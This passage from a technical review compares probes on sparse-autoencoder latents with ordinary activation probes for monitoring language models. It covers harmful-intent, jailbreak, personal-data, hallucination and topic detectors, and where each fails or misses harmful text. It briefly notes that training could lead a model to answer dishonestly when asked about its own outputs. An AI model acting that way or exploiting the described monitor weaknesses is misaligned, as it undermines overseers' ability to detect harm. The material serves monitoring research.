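Gallifant and colleagues got these results with all the latents. When they kept only the 10, 20 or 50 with the largest mean difference, the latents did worse than last-token activations. Tillman and Mossing used the same kind of ranking but kept 1,000. If the training passages are all in English, the ranking can only pick out latents that separate English examples. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues studied had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, so it would rank near the top, but its AUROC on French text was only 0.64.

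Heindrich and colleagues found a similar problem when the subject changed instead of the language. They searched Gemma 2's SAEs for latents that show whether a question is answerable. Latents chosen on one dataset often failed on others, even though the SAE contained different latents that worked well on those datasets. Using more latents improved results on the original dataset but not on the new ones.

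Anthropic's SAE had an advantage here because 90% of its training mix was biology text. It could learn latents for finer distinctions within the subject, and some of them may have worked in several languages. Anthropic also read the middle layer, while OpenAI read a later one, which may be more closely tied to the language of the text. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled raw activations in some of their comparisons. If they did so for the translated prompts, that weak baseline may account for part of the gap.

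Neither team varied these factors one at a time. But Anthropic's test kept the content fixed and used an SAE trained for the subject, both of which probably improved the latents' performance. OpenAI's result is therefore probably the better guide for a developer who applies a general-purpose SAE to what users write.

### Choosing a method

Tillman and Mossing's advice depends on how much data and computing power the developer has. If there is enough computing power to process every passage again, they consider asking the model directly a strong starting point. With plenty of labelled examples, they recommend a prompted probe if the developer can handle the extra processing for each passage, or a latent probe if the developer can train an SAE beforehand. (A suitable public SAE would remove most of that initial computation.) If neither is feasible, they recommend a plain last-token probe, which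 improves a lot with more examples.

The researchers did not compare any of these methods with a classifier fine-tuned for the task, which they say is often the preferred choice when labelled data exist. They mention informally that a fine-tuned moderation model does at least as well as their best methods on harassment and violence. That model is much smaller than GPT-4o, but it had its own training set, which was larger than theirs. They expect their findings to matter most where nobody plans to fine-tune a separate monitor for each task.

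They also think they underestimated how well asking the model can work, because they put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering. However, training could give a model an incentive to answer dishonestly when asked about its own outputs. A probe that needs no question avoids triggering this behaviour.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also reports that probes used alone are less accurate than classifiers built on a separate language model, and that developers therefore often add one as a second stage. David and Fomin cite results from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) in which, at a 1% false positive rate, a probe had a recall of 43% and the best language-model monitor about 55%. The probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation.

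## Latents against ordinary probes across many tasks

Anthropic compared latents with raw activations on one subject. OpenAI did so on four, and there latents did well against a plain last-token probe. A developer monitoring another concept needs to know how often latents help in general. Kantamneni and colleagues measured this on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text.

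Some questions concern facts a model probably knows, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others look harder, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

The team read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the latent probes, it ranked latents by how much their mean activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on those. It used Gemma Scope SAEs of three sizes, from 16,000 to a million latents. Size made little difference, but SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes, so the team used the least sparse SAE of each size.

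The baselines were five ways to classify raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most)
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the training texts most similar to it
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

### Adding latents to a strong set of methods

A latent probe that beats one baseline helps little if the developer would have used a better baseline anyway. In an invented example, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.85, nearest neighbours 0.88, a small neural network 0.91 and a latent probe 0.89. The latent probe beats two of the three baselines, but a developer who already tries all three would choose the neural network and gain nothing from the latent probe.

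Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether latents improve the result for someone who already has all five baselines. They call this test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with the baselines alone and again with the latent probes added:

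gain = test AUROC of the method picked from baselines and latent probes − test AUROC of the method picked from baselines alone

The gain can be negative. If the latent probe in the example happens to score 0.92 on the validation data and the neural network scores 0.91, the developer will pick the latent probe and get 0.89 in use instead of 0.91. Someone who picked the winner by test scores would never see such a loss. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe making the mistake of picking by test scores. Their early results seemed to show latents winning on some very noisy datasets, but when they chose methods by validation score, they could not reliably tell in advance where latents would win.

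With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a latent probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding latents slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The team suggests that Anthropic's bioweapons data may be one of the few datasets where latents do better.

The test slightly favours the baselines. A commenter on *Takeaways* objected that the team used a single layer for every task and chose the one where the baselines did best on average. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, performance will drop more for a probe with 16 latents than for a baseline that can combine thousands of weakly related entries. Someone who replied accepted the point but expected it to make little difference.

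### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected probes on SAE latents to do worse than ordinary probes when data were plentiful, because an SAE discards part of the activation. They thought latents might do better in harder conditions. A probe on a few meaningful latents can't fit chance patterns in a small sample as easily as a probe on thousands of raw activation entries can.

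| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | baselines with and without latents | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | baselines with and without latents | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half the training labels flipped | one latent probe against logistic regression | no gain |
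| Distribution shift | altered test texts for 8 datasets | one latent probe against logistic regression | often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so validation scores could not be used to choose a method, and the methods had to be compared directly. In the first two, the procedure picked latent probes on up to 40 datasets, but this didn't raise the average.

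To create the distribution shift, the team translated some test texts, changed how names were written in others, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. It then tested whether the latents did poorly on three of these tasks because the probes relied on irrelevant latents. The team had a language model rank each probe's eight main latents by how relevant their labels were, and retrained the probe on only the most relevant ones. On two tasks, keeping a single latent raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, which were small gains compared with the loss from the shift. On the third, the team concluded that the probe needed all eight. The larger problem seems to be that relevant latents stop firing, as the "living room" latent did in French.

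Latents did have one advantage when labels were wrong. CoLA is a public dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels the team checked. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A single latent has only a threshold to fit, so it can't learn the labellers' individual mistakes. But the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right.

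The team tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was well within the noise.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a narrower test on a concept that matters more for safety: whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied. They chose this task partly because they thought latents would have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

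The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the unfamiliar set had 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmful prompts used wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar set used different kinds of rewording from the training set.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did not fit even the training set well. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Tuning the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

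The linear probe already scored close to the maximum, so this task could show whether latents match it but left them little room to do better. The team had also used latents to find and remove false cues from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have a short list of latents for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or it may have latents for false cues as well as for real signs of harm, so that limiting a probe to a few latents would not make it more likely to use the real signs. They suspect a mixture of these.

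After this project, the team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. It described its result as disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change. It also cited negative results from other groups, known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the small number of tasks on which SAEs had clearly beaten a good baseline. The team still recommended SAEs for investigating strange model behaviour and faulty datasets. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

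### What a perfect dictionary would be worth

In a discussion of the results, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, wrote that a complete and crisp decomposition of activations into understandable concepts should have produced better results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, probes on a few latents might still not generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

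For example, suppose harmful intent depends a little on each of 200 concepts, such as poisons, stalking and fraud, and an SAE has a perfect latent for every one. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss requests that involve only the other 180. A linear probe on the raw activation can give weight to all 200, so it would perform better even though the SAE has no faults.

Nanda replied that he would have been content if latents had performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but he took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or the SAE is bad, and in both cases the SAE is less useful for a task that people care about. He added that he had changed his priorities because of all the evidence together.

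Nanda is right in practical terms, since the DeepMind results show that the SAEs tested were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent when labels were available. The results for small sets of latents don't show how well latents represent the model's own concepts, because the choice of target could also explain the failure. Another of the team's measurements bears more directly on that question. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, and compared it with the probe on the original activations. The reconstruction probe's AUROC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the tuned SAE. Marks's objection doesn't cover this result, which suggests that the SAE discarded information the probe needed.

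Marks ran no experiment, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests part of the argument on artificial data. When the researchers used the true dictionary to search for the best sparse explanation of each activation separately, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. The same search with an SAE's dictionary did not match that result. A perfect dictionary can therefore help a monitor generalise, but the label in the paper's main illustration depends on a single concept, which is the case where Marks's objection is weakest.

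Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a better test of interpretability would be whether the latent predicts the model's behaviour, such as a refusal. But a developer enforcing a written policy needs a monitor that follows the policy's definition.

### Detection in *AXBENCH*

Wu and colleagues took all 500 concepts in *AXBENCH* from the labels of existing latents, so the concepts should have suited latents. Someone building a monitor for a concept of their own choosing has no guarantee that a matching latent exists.

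Even so, the best detector was one of the simplest. Difference-in-means averages the activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the direction to read. Its mean AUROC was 0.942, against 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.929 for asking a language model whether the concept was present. All three beat the 0.917 of the best latent chosen with labelled examples. (*AXBENCH* also ranked SAEs low for steering a model's output, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes, but that is a separate test.)

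The gap between 0.917 and 0.940 is small, and a single latent is at a disadvantage against a probe with thousands of weights. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) made a more even comparison. For each class of text, it used the same 600 labelled texts to choose one latent and one coordinate from a simple linear decomposition of the model's representation, then tested both on 1,200 other texts. The coordinates did better, but the SAEs had only 1,024 latents each, and larger SAEs might have contained better latents.

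### Safety classification and transfer between model sizes

Gallifant and colleagues got more favourable results. Their latent classifiers reached macro F1 scores above 0.8 on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language (macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class). The classifiers often beat both a probe on the last token's activation and a classifier on weighted word counts.

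Their method differed from Kantamneni and colleagues' method in two ways that probably matter. It kept every latent instead of 16 or 128, and it summed each latent's values over all tokens. But the activation probe used only the last token, and the attention-pooling test showed that much of the latents' advantage can disappear once the baseline can also use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried converting latent values to zeros and ones, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, and found no significant benefit.

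Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and leave it to future work to determine how much of it depends on the task. Their own multilingual results are also mixed. In one comparison, a small selection of latents performed better on average than the full set and varied less. A developer has reason to compare using all latents across a whole text with a last-token probe, but not to assume it will beat the best available probe.

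The same study tested whether a small model can help oversee a larger one. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B answered factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The researchers ran the same questions through the smaller Gemma 2 2B and trained a classifier on its latents to predict whether the larger model had answered correctly. This worked nearly as well as using the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. F1 was above 80% when the prompt included the right supporting passage, and fell by about 20% when the researchers removed or altered the passage.

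This could reduce the compute needed for monitoring, but the classifier was given only the question and the passage, not the answer. It could do well just by detecting hard questions and unhelpful passages, and it could not detect when the larger model got an easy question wrong.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

All of these tests start with a concept someone has already named, and nearly all supply labelled examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains most of the negative results. They distinguish tasks where the concept is an input ("Does this text mention dogs?") from tasks where it is the output ("What makes people click on a headline?"). An ordinary probe can learn to predict clicks, but it doesn't produce a list of reasons. An SAE trained on headlines has latents for topics such as protests and economic inequality, and a researcher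 can rank them by how well they predict clicks.

They attribute the poor results on known concepts to the information an SAE discards. This loss doesn't by itself rule out an advantage for latents when examples are few, so the scarce-data results matter. They also acknowledge that latents may be worth using for known concepts when cost matters.

Marks is more interested in a case between these two, where the developer knows the concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. His example is a classifier that infers professions from biographies and has learned to use gender as a cue. If gender and profession are always paired in the training data, no relabelling will separate them. Marks and his co-authors instead found the latents for gender and removed their influence. He later learned that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the example was easier than he had thought. Another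 participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often be unable to create the missing data. The problem seems more plausible for honesty, where a developer might want to distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks the user believes. When the two answers are the same, the developer can't distinguish these models by labelling answers as correct or incorrect.

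A developer may also want to catch kinds of harm that nobody has anticipated. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors from about 206,000 harmless examples and no harmful ones. The simpler of their two methods uses the latents at the last token of the model's response. It sorts the harmless examples into clusters with similar latents, then keeps only the latents that fire most often. For a new response, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up how far each of these latents is from the cluster's average. A high score means the response is unusual. For example, if the cluster's average is (2, 0, 1) and the new response's latents are (2, 3, 0), the score is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. The second method adjusts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

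The team tested these on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. These are the averages for the five larger of its six models:

| Detector | Trained on harmful examples? | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on activations | yes | 0.986 | 94% |
| Distance from cluster average, on latents | no | 0.904 | 47% |
| Reconstruction error of adjusted SAEs | no | 0.909 | 62% |
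| Gaussian mixture on activations | no | 0.903 | 61% |

The Gaussian mixture represents the harmless activations as several overlapping clouds and flags anything far from all of them. It uses no SAE and does about as well as the methods that do. The choice of baseline matters here too, because another clustering method improved from 0.692 to 0.806 when the team moved it from raw activations to latents, and that comparison alone would have made latents look essential.

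The detectors built without examples of harm caught some harmful responses, but missed 38% to 53% of them at a 5% false positive rate. A detector trained on labelled examples of known harms may also catch new ones, as the linear probe did in the DeepMind test, where it scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts.

An unusual response may also be harmless, and the score doesn't show which concept made it unusual. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources, the simpler method's AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning that harmless text tended to score as more suspicious than harmful text. Rescaling the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. With the same rescaling, the second method beat the linear probe on all six. But the labelled data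 used for rescaling came from the same sources as the test data, so this no longer tested whether the methods could detect harms that nobody had thought to label.

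## Labelling text as it is written: personal data and topics

Most of the monitors described so far assign one label to a whole prompt or reply. A developer who wants to redact a phone number, or stop a reply at the point where it turns harmful, needs a label for each token. If the model is still writing, the monitor must label each token using only the text produced so far.

### Judging an unfinished text

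If a monitor scores only finished replies, users who see each reply as it is written may read harmful text before it is flagged. Holding every reply back until the check is over avoids this but makes all users wait. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common compromise in which the same classifier runs repeatedly on the partial reply. The classifier has to reread the opening each time, and it tends to stop harmful replies late because it was trained on complete ones.

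*SentGuard* (2026) checks text at the end of each sentence, because checking at every token requires a classifier call for each token and often means judging an incomplete phrase. A monitor that reads the model's own activations avoids most of this extra computation, since the model has already produced those activations. But it still has to judge incomplete phrases, and it can't withdraw an alarm. If a reply describes a scam and then explains how to avoid it, the monitor may raise an alarm before the explanation appears, whereas a classifier that reads the whole reply can take the explanation into account.

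Longer replies also cause more false alarms, as with max-pooling. At the earlier rate of one wrong flag per thousand tokens, a rule that stops at the first flag would interrupt 63% of harmless 1,000-token replies. Li, Sheng and colleagues let the developer choose how many flagged tokens it takes to stop a reply. Waiting for three flagged tokens would cut the 63% to 8%, though the reduction would be smaller if false flags cluster.

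Training such a monitor usually requires labels for individual tokens, which are expensive. Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model pick out the harmful sentences in about 29,000 responses, then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. Their monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing, on average, the first 18% of a response. But it also receives the prompt, and 99% of the harmful responses in their data answered harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless responses. Some of the early detection may therefore come from detecting harmful prompts.

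Labels for whole responses are cheaper to collect, but *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a monitor trained only on the final token may classify finished responses accurately and still miss harmful content while the response is being written.

SAE latents offer a way around this, because a latent that responds to a harmful phrase fires at that phrase even if nobody has marked its position. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses latents from a safety classifier and texts labelled only as safe or unsafe. It takes each latent's maximum strength in each text, then scores the latent by the difference between the means of these maxima for safe and unsafe texts, divided by the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. It keeps about 32 latents. A token's risk score is the sum of their strengths at that token, each multiplied by the latent's score.

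On three sets of model responses, the latents had an average F1 of 84.3%, against 77.0% for the best monitor trained on token labels. Nearly all of the lead came from one dataset, where the latents scored 88.8% and the other monitor 63.7%. On the other two, the latents were 3.4 points behind and 0.2 points ahead. The timing results are more convincing. In 300 responses where people had marked the first unsafe token, the latents tended to flag the response close to that token, while two monitors trained on token labels often stopped the response too early. The comparison doesn't include a probe on the same classifier's raw activations, so it can't show whether the latents were necessary.

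### From text the model reads to text it writes

A language model first computes the activations for all the tokens in a prompt in one pass (prefill). It then writes its reply one token at a time (decoding), reusing stored results for earlier tokens. In both steps, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Feeding a finished conversation back into the model therefore produces the same activations as when the model wrote its part, apart from small rounding differences.

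This makes training much easier. People or a stronger model can label a finished text after reading all of it, and the developer can collect its activations in a single pass. The same monitor code works while the model is writing. However, each label arrives one step late, because a token's activation exists only after the model has chosen the token and begun to compute the next one. A system that must never show a flagged token has to hold each token back for that step.

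The argument applies to the model's computation but not to its choice of words, so a monitor trained on text from another source is still subject to a distribution shift when the model writes in its own style.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give some evidence of how large this shift is. They trained probes on raw activations to flag invented names, dates and citations, using labels from a language model with web search. For a probe on the open model Mistral Small 24B, training on answers by Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral's own answers changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02. The kind of text mattered more. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

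Even a monitor that transfers well can be too inaccurate to act on. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe caught 65% of the invented items at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about three items in an answer with 30 correct names and dates. Obeso and colleagues also made the model say "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. Reducing false answers meaningfully in this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

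### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal data from users' messages to its AI agents before passing them on for further processing. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Nguyen, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the monitor Rakuten put into use and call it the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for language models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells interpretability tools, published the work with Rakuten, its client, and advertises the project to other customers in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

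The monitor labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. It runs on users' messages in English and Japanese, not on text that a model is generating. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message, and the monitor reads that model's activations at layer 12 through an SAE with 32,768 latents.

The SAE keeps only the strongest latent values across a stretch of text, so a latent can be zero on one token because other latents fired more strongly later in the message. This is acceptable for a message that has already arrived, but in a reply still being written the later tokens don't exist yet, so the developer would need a rule that doesn't depend on them, such as a fixed threshold for each latent.

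To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages. It then tested them on three sets: synthetic messages like those used in training, a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to real traffic, and real messages from Rakuten's traffic. The real messages were more varied in format and length, and contained a different mix of personal data.

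Latent probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, and the gap was especially wide on real messages. Attention probes did better than the simpler activation probes but worse than the latent probes. The team tried many settings for the attention probes and several types of classifier on raw activations, so the result isn't due to an obviously weak baseline.

The team also compared the probes with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it had fine-tuned for the task. The latent probe equalled DeBERTa on exact matches, where the flagged tokens must coincide with the whole name or address. DeBERTa had higher recall on partial matches, where at least half of the tokens must be flagged. A monitor can fail the exact test even when nothing leaks, for example by flagging a whole address and the word before it. Failing the partial test means that the monitor missed more than half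 of the tokens, so the latent probe more often let through most of a name or address.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that a fine-tuned model is better in some settings. They argue that probes are easier to extend, because a developer who already runs Llama on every message can add a probe for another kind of data with almost no extra computation and without affecting the existing probes. Adding a task to a fine-tuned model means training it again or running a second one. They also say the latents their probe uses are easy to interpret, but they don't report results on this.

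The probe was about 10 times cheaper to run than asking GPT-5 Mini to find the personal data, and 500 times cheaper than asking Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The customer page gives the range as 15 to 500. The savings come from running a small model that writes no output, so a probe on raw activations would bring the same savings. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 51% when prompted to do the task, compared with 96% for the latent probe on the same model. Only the probe was trained on examples of the task, so a fine-tuned Llama would have been a closer comparison.

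### Why latents may have transferred better

The result surprised the Goodfire team because Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues had reported negative results on unfamiliar data. The team offers several possible reasons for the difference. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those tests, and the task required a label for each token instead of one for the whole prompt. The SAE was also smaller than most relative to the size of the activations, with 8 latents per activation entry instead of the more usual 32. A smaller SAE may split concepts less, which would help when there are few training examples.

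Language is another possible reason. On synthetic data, latent probes did better than activation probes on Japanese and on mixed text, but not on English alone. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger SAE, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language.

Latents were also more robust when the team corrupted some of the training labels, including on English text. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such gain, but they flipped yes-or-no labels, whereas this team changed labels from one type of personal data to another, such as from name to address.

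Probes trained on synthetic data can work well on real data without using latents. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data for activation probes trained on synthetic examples. A developer in Rakuten's position has good reason to test a latent probe as well, but would need a sample of real messages to choose between the methods.

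### Seven topics in one reply

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, used latents to label text as a model writes it. Their system, TopicScope, assigns every token one of seven business topics: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources or healthcare. A phone company could use such a monitor to detect when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

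GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations, each with one prompt and one reply, and marked where each topic started and ended. Most of the replies covered several topics in turn. A quarter of the conversations with several topics changed topic without phrases such as "on a separate note", to stop detectors from relying on them. Gemma 3 1B and 4B then processed the conversations, and public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs converted the activations at ten of their later layers into latents.

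Each of these SAEs has 16,384 latents, and TopicScope keeps 150 per layer, or 1,500 in total. Mallagundla and Patel tried several ways to choose them:

- **Summation** keeps the latents with the largest total strength over the training text. It uses no labels, so it can fill the list with latents that fire strongly on every topic.
- **The F-statistic** compares how much a latent's mean differs between topics with how much its strength varies within a topic. A latent for commas would score low, and one for invoices would probably score high.
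- **Group lasso** trains a linear probe on all the latents, with a penalty that removes those that add little to its predictions.
- **Dynamic selection** takes the 150 strongest latents at each layer afresh for every token. The detector then needs an input for every latent that might appear, about 54,000 in all.

A single word such as "account" could belong to several topics, so each detector also uses earlier tokens, but not later ones. The first detector, a GRU (gated recurrent unit), keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. The second, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, combines the inputs from the latest 379 tokens. The third, a small transformer, can use every earlier token.

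These are the macro F1 scores, in per cent, on held-out conversations that Gemma 3 4B read:

| Input | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Dynamic selection | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

Using labels to choose latents raised the GRU's score by 9 points and made the GRU less dependent on any one layer. When Mallagundla and Patel set the inputs from a single layer to zero, the summation GRU's overlap score (a stricter measure than F1) fell by up to 32.5 points, and the F-statistic GRU's fell by up to 1.2.

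However, latents were no more accurate than raw activations. ConvNeXt on raw activations had the best score in the table. The GRU's 0.1-point lead with the F-statistic is too small to mean anything, since the settings list only one random seed.

### Labelling Gemma's own replies

Mallagundla and Patel next ran the same detectors, without retraining, on replies that Gemma wrote to 1,000 of the test prompts. Nobody had labelled these replies, so the researchers compared the detectors' labels with the topics in the prompt. Purity is the share of a reply's tokens that the detector labels with a requested topic. Full coverage is the share of replies in which every requested topic gets at least a tenth of the tokens. If a user asks a legal and a financial question, and the detector labels 60% of the reply's tokens legal, 35% financial and 5% healthcare, the purity is 95% and the reply counts as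 fully covered.

Purity was between 90% and 98% on both models when latents were chosen by label or afresh for each token. Random labels would score about 38%, because the average conversation covers 2.65 of the seven topics. The GRU on Gemma 3 4B had a purity of 95.3% both with F-statistic latents and with raw activations.

Summation latents transferred much less well. The summation ConvNeXt on Gemma 3 4B had a purity of 98.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to these prompts, but only 75.8% on Gemma's own replies. Gemma's activations for a given text don't depend on who wrote it, but this doesn't guarantee that latents will work equally well on different text. Gemma's replies were about 50% longer and worded differently, and latents chosen without labels performed poorly with these changes.

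Full coverage was lower, at 67% to 84% for most of the detectors with label-selected latents. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the shortfall to Gemma, which seems to leave out some topics when prompted for many. This is plausible because coverage was near 100% on prompts with one topic and at most 62% on prompts with four.

Neither measure shows whether the right tokens got the right label. A detector that swapped the labels on the legal and financial passages in the example would score just as well on both. A detector could also score well by picking up the requested topics from the prompt and choosing among them. The results therefore support transfer to generated text, but they don't show that the detectors find the exact point where the topic changes.

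### Size and running cost

The clearest advantage Mallagundla and Patel found for latents is that they allow smaller detectors. A detector on a fixed set of latents has 1,500 inputs, whichever model it monitors, and between 1.4 and 3.6 million parameters. A detector on ten layers of raw activations from Gemma 3 4B has 25,600 inputs and between 7.6 and 20.7 million parameters. Each extra input adds 256 weights to the ConvNeXt or transformer detector and 768 to the GRU.

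The comparison leaves out the SAE. Because these SAEs use JumpReLU, the monitor can compute only the 1,500 latents it needs. That takes one encoder row per latent, with 2,560 weights each on Gemma 3 4B, or 3.84 million more parameters:

| Detector on Gemma 3 4B | Fixed latents, detector only | Fixed latents with encoder rows | Raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 2.1 million | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
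| ConvNeXt | 3.6 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

The latent monitors are still smaller, but the difference is modest except for the GRU. Their total size grows with the model because a wider model needs longer encoder rows. On Gemma 3 1B, the rows add only 1.73 million parameters.

Dynamic selection loses the advantage altogether. Its detectors have 14.9 to 42.5 million parameters, and the monitor must compute every latent at all ten layers to find the strongest, which takes about 420 million encoder weights.

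Reading a single layer may be a simpler way to shrink a detector on raw activations. For Gemma 3 4B, a GRU that did this would have 2,560 inputs and about 2.9 million parameters, and it wouldn't need an SAE. Mallagundla and Patel didn't train such a detector. With one layer removed, their raw-activation GRU on this model never lost more than 2.8 points of overlap. This suggests that the ten layers carry much of the same information, though one layer alone could still do much worse than all ten.

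All of these monitors except the dynamic ones are tiny compared with a model of 4 billion parameters. TopicScope also uses activations that Gemma computes anyway, while Rakuten's monitor has to run an 8-billion-parameter model on every message. A developer who already has the activations will seldom choose a monitor based on a difference of a few million parameters, and the labels on the latents may matter more.

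### Inserting, removing and reordering passages

To test whether the detectors cope with ordinary changes to a reply, Mallagundla and Patel edited whole passages, whereas the synonym test described earlier replaced single words. They inserted jokes or small talk between topics, removed the passage on one requested topic, or changed the order of the passages. As a control, they swapped a passage for one on the same topic from another conversation, and the scores did not change. Gemma read each edited reply from the beginning.

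With dynamic selection, no edit lowered macro F1 by more than 5 points. The largest loss was for the transformer on Gemma 3 1B, after reordering. Every reply in the training data had answered the questions in the order of the prompt, and the transformer can attend to the prompt, so it had probably learned to rely on that order. ConvNeXt, which uses only the latest 379 tokens, lost at most 1.1 points under any edit.

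Mallagundla and Patel didn't run these tests on the detectors that read raw activations, so the robustness may come from the detectors or the training data rather than the latents.

The failure on one topic was also larger than the average shows. After the team inserted small talk, the GRU with F-statistic latents on Gemma 3 1B labelled many more of the surrounding tokens as general news. Its precision on that topic fell from 84% to 61%, while its precision on the other topics changed by 1 or 2 points. A company that used the general news label to detect when an assistant goes off topic would get many more false alarms.

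When the team removed a passage, the detectors still labelled an average of 1% to 4% of the remaining tokens with its topic. The share was 7% to 8% for enterprise documents, perhaps because a memo about staffing reads much like a human resources plan. ConvNeXt made this mistake least often, but with 90% to 100% confidence when it did.

TopicScope has no label for text outside the seven topics, so it assigns a business topic even to a joke. A developer could try to catch such text by looking for low confidence. Mallagundla and Patel measured how well confidence separated real tokens from inserted ones. With group lasso latents, the AUROC was at least 0.80 for all three detectors on both models. With dynamic selection, ConvNeXt scored 0.54 on Gemma 3 1B and 0.51 on Gemma 3 4B, so it was about as confident on the jokes as on the real text. Yet the macro F1 scores of these two detectors, 97.3%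 and 97.1%, were among the highest in the study. Mallagundla and Patel suggest adding an off-topic class, which would require training examples of text outside the seven topics.

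## Reward-hacking monitors and the alternatives to latents

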